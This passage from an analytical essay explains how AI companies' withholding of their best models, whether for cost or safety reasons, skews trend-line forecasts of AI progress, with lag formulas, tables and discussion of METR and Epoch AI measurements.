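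Companies have much less reason to keep secret why they are holding a model back, or what safety condition would end the hold, because neither reveals what the model costs. Cost and capacity figures become less sensitive with age. If Anthropic published how many racks could run Mythos Preview in April 2026, competitors would learn little about its current costs, because it has since replaced that model with newer ones.

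## How unreleased models distort forecasts of AI progress

People who forecast AI progress often plot the scores of past models against their release dates and extend the line. If companies release only some of the models they build, the line tracks the best released models, which may be well behind the best ones built. Statisticians call this a selection effect, because the way the data were chosen affects the result.

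One of the most widely used lines comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times skilled professionals on software tasks, gives the same tasks to AI agents, and fits a curve showing how an agent's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours, although it usually finishes them much faster.

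A forecast based on a trend line can go out of date within weeks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) looks back at a forecast she made on 14 January, before she joined METR. The best model METR had measured by then, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. At the long-run growth rate, the best horizon would reach a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and Cotra raised her median forecast to 24 hours in case progress had sped up. Three weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours.

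Anthropic almost certainly had Opus 4.6, or something close to it, when Cotra made her forecast. If she had started from 12 hours instead of five, the same growth rate would have given about 41 hours. But the 12-hour estimate had a range of 5 to 66 hours. By November, METR's highest figure for a public model was 27 hours, close to Cotra's original median. METR had switched to harder tasks, though, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

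On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, its earlier models had improved by about 13.6 points a year. Anthropic placed Claude Mythos Preview, which was not on general sale, 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead of it. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic put on general sale nine days after announcing Preview, was only about one point above the trend. Anyone who plotted only the models on general sale would have missed the jump.

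The jump may be smaller than it looks. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may tune its models more closely to its internal benchmarks, and that the gain may be temporary if it came from an unusual amount of computing. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outsiders estimated Mythos's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a public combination of 37 benchmarks, and found it roughly on trend.

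### When the lag changes

Suppose the best public model is always L years behind the best model inside the companies, and that progress inside is steady. Then:

```
public level at time t    =  internal level at time (t − L)

public rate of progress   =  internal rate  ×  (1 − yearly change in L)
```

The trend line for public models is late but has the right slope as long as the lag between developing a model and releasing it stays constant. If the lag changes, the slope is wrong too, even when progress inside the companies is steady. If the lag grows from two months to six over a year, the public sees only eight months of progress in twelve, and AI seems to slow by a third. If it shrinks from six months to two, the public sees 16 months of progress, and AI seems to speed up.

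Past releases aren't enough to tell whether the lag between internal use and release will grow or shrink. Suppose two companies have always released their best model four months after their staff began using it, one because serving it is expensive and the other because its safety work takes that long. At both companies, the time horizon of the best internal model doubles every 3.6 months, and both now sell a model with a 10-hour horizon.

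| What happens over the next year | Lag at the end | Horizon of the model on sale |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper serving shortens the first company's wait | 1 month | about 180 hours |
| The second company's safety work takes as long as before | 4 months | about 100 hours |
| The second company's safety work takes longer | 8 months | about 47 hours |

A forecaster who extended the earlier trend would have predicted about 100 hours for both companies. Chip deliveries and falling costs help predict when a cost-driven hold will end, but they are little help in predicting the end of a safety hold, which lasts until safeguards or rules change. That took 19 days for Claude Fable 5, but other safety holds may have no foreseeable end.

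A lag caused by cost can also persist across a series of models. Each model gets cheaper to serve, but by the time it goes on sale, the company may have built a larger one that is still too expensive to release. Nesov's estimates suggest that cost became less of a constraint after 2024, when hardware for serving began to catch up with hardware for training. The safety holds of 2026, however, lengthened the lag. If companies increasingly keep their best research systems for themselves, as many of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected, the public won't get those systems even if serving becomes cheaper.

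### How long a cost-driven hold should last

Suppose a model costs k times as much to serve as customers will pay, and the cost falls g-fold a year. After t years the cost has fallen by a factor of g^t, so the model becomes affordable when g^t equals k:

```
waiting time in years  =  ln k / ln g
```

The table's 13-fold rate of decline is Epoch AI's estimate for the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score. The threefold rate is a slower one, invented for comparison.

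| How many times too expensive (k) | Wait if cost falls 13-fold a year | Wait if cost falls 3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 4.3 months | 10 months |
| 5 | 7.5 months | 18 months |
| 10 | 10.8 months | 25 months |

Even a large cost gap closes fairly quickly because the wait grows with the logarithm of the gap, k. Doubling k from 5 to 10 adds only about three months at the faster rate.

But much of the 13-fold decline happens because developers train smaller models that reach the same score, not because a given model becomes cheaper to run. After 7.5 months, customers would probably get the large model's abilities from a different, cheaper model, and the original might never go on sale. The faster rate can therefore be used to forecast when the public will get an ability, but it would give too early a date for the release of a particular model, whose cost falls only through better chips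 and software.

Costs also fall in steps when new racks arrive. Claude Mythos Preview cost 2.5 times as much per token as Fable 5, which Anthropic released nine weeks after announcing Preview. If costs fell at a steady 13-fold a year, a drop that large would have taken over four months, so either costs fell faster or something else lowered the price.

The formula doesn't work for a company that holds a model back because its chips are worth more elsewhere. If new software doubles the output of every model, the smaller model still earns more per chip-hour by the same ratio, unless prices change. To predict when the company will release the larger model, a forecaster needs to know about chip deliveries and demand.

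### How much progress a hold hides

When the time horizon doubles at a steady rate, the length of a hold determines how far the public record falls behind:

```
internal horizon / public horizon  =  2 ^ (length of hold / doubling time)
```

METR's November update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time for the length of tasks models can complete at about 3.6 months. If a developer holds back a model for that long, the public record therefore understates this length by half. For example, if the best public model has a horizon of 27 hours, an unreleased model 3.6 months ahead has a horizon of about 54 hours.

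The result depends on which doubling time the forecaster uses. In January, METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of about 131 days for models since 2023 and 196 days for the whole series. Cloutier and colleagues based realistic lags on the time between the end of training and release. GPT-4 came out 218 days after OpenAI finished training it. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February, which would make the gap before Fable 5's release 114 days. The table shows how many times longer the unreleased model's horizon would be.

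| Lag | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 131 days | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 days (Mythos Preview's announcement to Fable 5) | 1.5 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 114 days (end of Mythos training to Fable 5) | 2.1 times | 1.8 times | 1.5 times |
| 218 days (end of GPT-4 training to release) | 4.0 times | 3.2 times | 2.2 times |

The Mythos lag was about half as long as GPT-4's, but at the recent pace of progress it hid a 2.1-fold gain, almost as much as GPT-4's lag hid at the slowest pace in the table. When progress speeds up, companies have to release models sooner to keep the public equally well informed.

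Part of each lag was ordinary testing, which companies would do even for a cheap, harmless model. METR's evaluations add a further delay, since each typically takes at least one or two weeks. METR also skips some models. When it updated its chart in May 2026, it had no results for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

The error is less serious when it concerns dates. A forecaster who overlooks a steady 3.6-month lag will predict every internal milestone 3.6 months too late, no matter how far away it is. That hardly matters in a forecast for 2040, but it matters a lot to someone judging whether a law will take effect before companies automate their own research.

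Plotting models by the date staff began using them would correct much of the error for past models. GPT-4 would move from March 2023 to August 2022 if dated from the end of its training. But companies seldom publish such dates promptly, and the newest internal models would still be missing until their release. This would leave gaps in the most recent part of the trend line, where forecasters look most closely.

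A withheld model is ahead of the public ones by the amount in the table only if it is on trend. Meta apparently held back Llama 4 Behemoth because it performed poorly, so adding an on-trend score for it would have made a forecast worse.

### What forecasters assume about unreleased models

METR cautions against treating its time-horizon chart as a complete record of the most capable models. It publishes a result only once a model is public, though it interprets "public" loosely. On 8 May it added an early version of Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use. In the same update it warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

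Epoch AI scores only models that have enough public benchmark results. It acknowledges that leading companies don't always release their most capable models, "for safety, commercial, or competitive reasons", but doesn't try to separate these reasons. It found that from January to late May 2026, the best open models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones, or six months if an open model needed a higher estimated score to count as having caught up. It warns that unreleased models may make the true gap larger. If a company had an unreleased model 3.6 months ahead of anything on sale, the four-month estimate would put open models seven or eight months behind it.

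The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, relied on different evidence in spring and autumn. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. New METR scores for public models were an important reason for the change.

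By November the project had evidence from inside Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used METR's estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. All of its forecasters now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Previously, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

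That milestone would occur inside a company, so not releasing the model wouldn't delay it, though the public might find out later. Slower research, such as OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning in August, could delay it. Forecasters therefore need to distinguish safety measures that restrict a model's sale from those that restrict its development.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's estimate came from an unusually close study of Anthropic, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises. Over eleven weeks, METR's staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing and the use of AI. They found that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

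Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace could explain the public models alone, but not the public and internal models together. He adds that the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Both numbers are within METR's confidence interval, so the increase is weak evidence, but an increase is what one would expect if the lag had been growing.

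When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4-fold. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

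Withholding estimates can also mislead forecasters. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In a private version that METR read, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

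### Computing for internal use

A forecaster who knew about every internal model would still have to guess how much computing AI companies use to run them. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who thinks these companies run their models with something like 10,000 times more computing than ordinary users can. That number is a rough impression, but they can run thousands of copies of a model or let it work on one problem for weeks.

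The usual measures of AI progress leave out how much computing a company uses internally. METR gives each agent a time limit and a token limit on each task, and checks that the token limit wasn't too low. Epoch AI's index combines benchmark scores. Both measures describe what a model can do under test conditions, so a company could double its internal computing without changing either one.

METR might have learned more at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped that part midway. Even that check might not have shown how many chips were serving customers and how many were running models for staff.

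The AI Futures Project also extrapolates from the revenue of the leading AI company, without modelling changes in the share of computing that goes to customers. If a company moved a fifth of its chips from customers to research, its revenue growth would slow just as its research sped up. A forecast based on revenue would then move in the wrong direction, unlike one based on the company's research speed.

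Better information from inside the companies can also make AI look less advanced. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. For the same models at an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Real research tasks are messier than METR's, which come with clear instructions and answers a computer can check.

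A model can be months ahead of anything on sale and still struggle with messy work, so Naam's comparison is consistent with the evidence that unreleased models are ahead. But a 33-fold difference is far larger than the twofold error from a 3.6-month hold. A forecaster who corrects for hidden models but ignores the difference between benchmarks and real work could end up further from the truth.

### The missing large models of 2024

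The opposite mistake is to conclude from a large model's absence that larger models don't work. The evidence seemed to support that conclusion in late 2024. Understanding AI pointed out that leading companies had spent a year releasing surprisingly strong small models, but no larger ones that were dramatically better. Claude 3.5 Opus hadn't appeared, and Google hadn't released a new large model since Gemini 1.0 Ultra a year earlier. The Information reported that OpenAI's Orion was a much smaller improvement on earlier models than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3.

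But companies would have left the same gap in releases if they had preferred to use their large models to train smaller ones, or if, as Nesov and Pope later argued, they had lacked the hardware to serve the large ones. So the gap alone was almost no evidence that larger models had stopped improving.

The reports of disappointing internal results were better evidence, and OpenAI's release of Orion as GPT-4.5 partly confirmed them. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had said in December 2024 that "pretraining as we know it will unquestionably end," referring to the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. He didn't imply that AI would stop improving.

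AI progress as a whole was speeding up at the time. Epoch AI later found that the best score on its index had begun rising about 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizons had begun growing 40% faster that October. Todd finds it ironic that the faster trend began just as people were saying that pretraining had hit a wall. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. Although the disappointment with Orion was real, a forecaster who took the missing large models as a sign of a general slowdown would have been badly wrong.

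The hardware explanation also implied that larger models would go on sale once companies had enough suitable racks. Anthropic's sale of Fable 5 to the public in June 2026 fits that prediction, if outside guesses about the model's size are right. The sale doesn't prove that size alone made the model better, because Anthropic had also had two years to improve its training methods.
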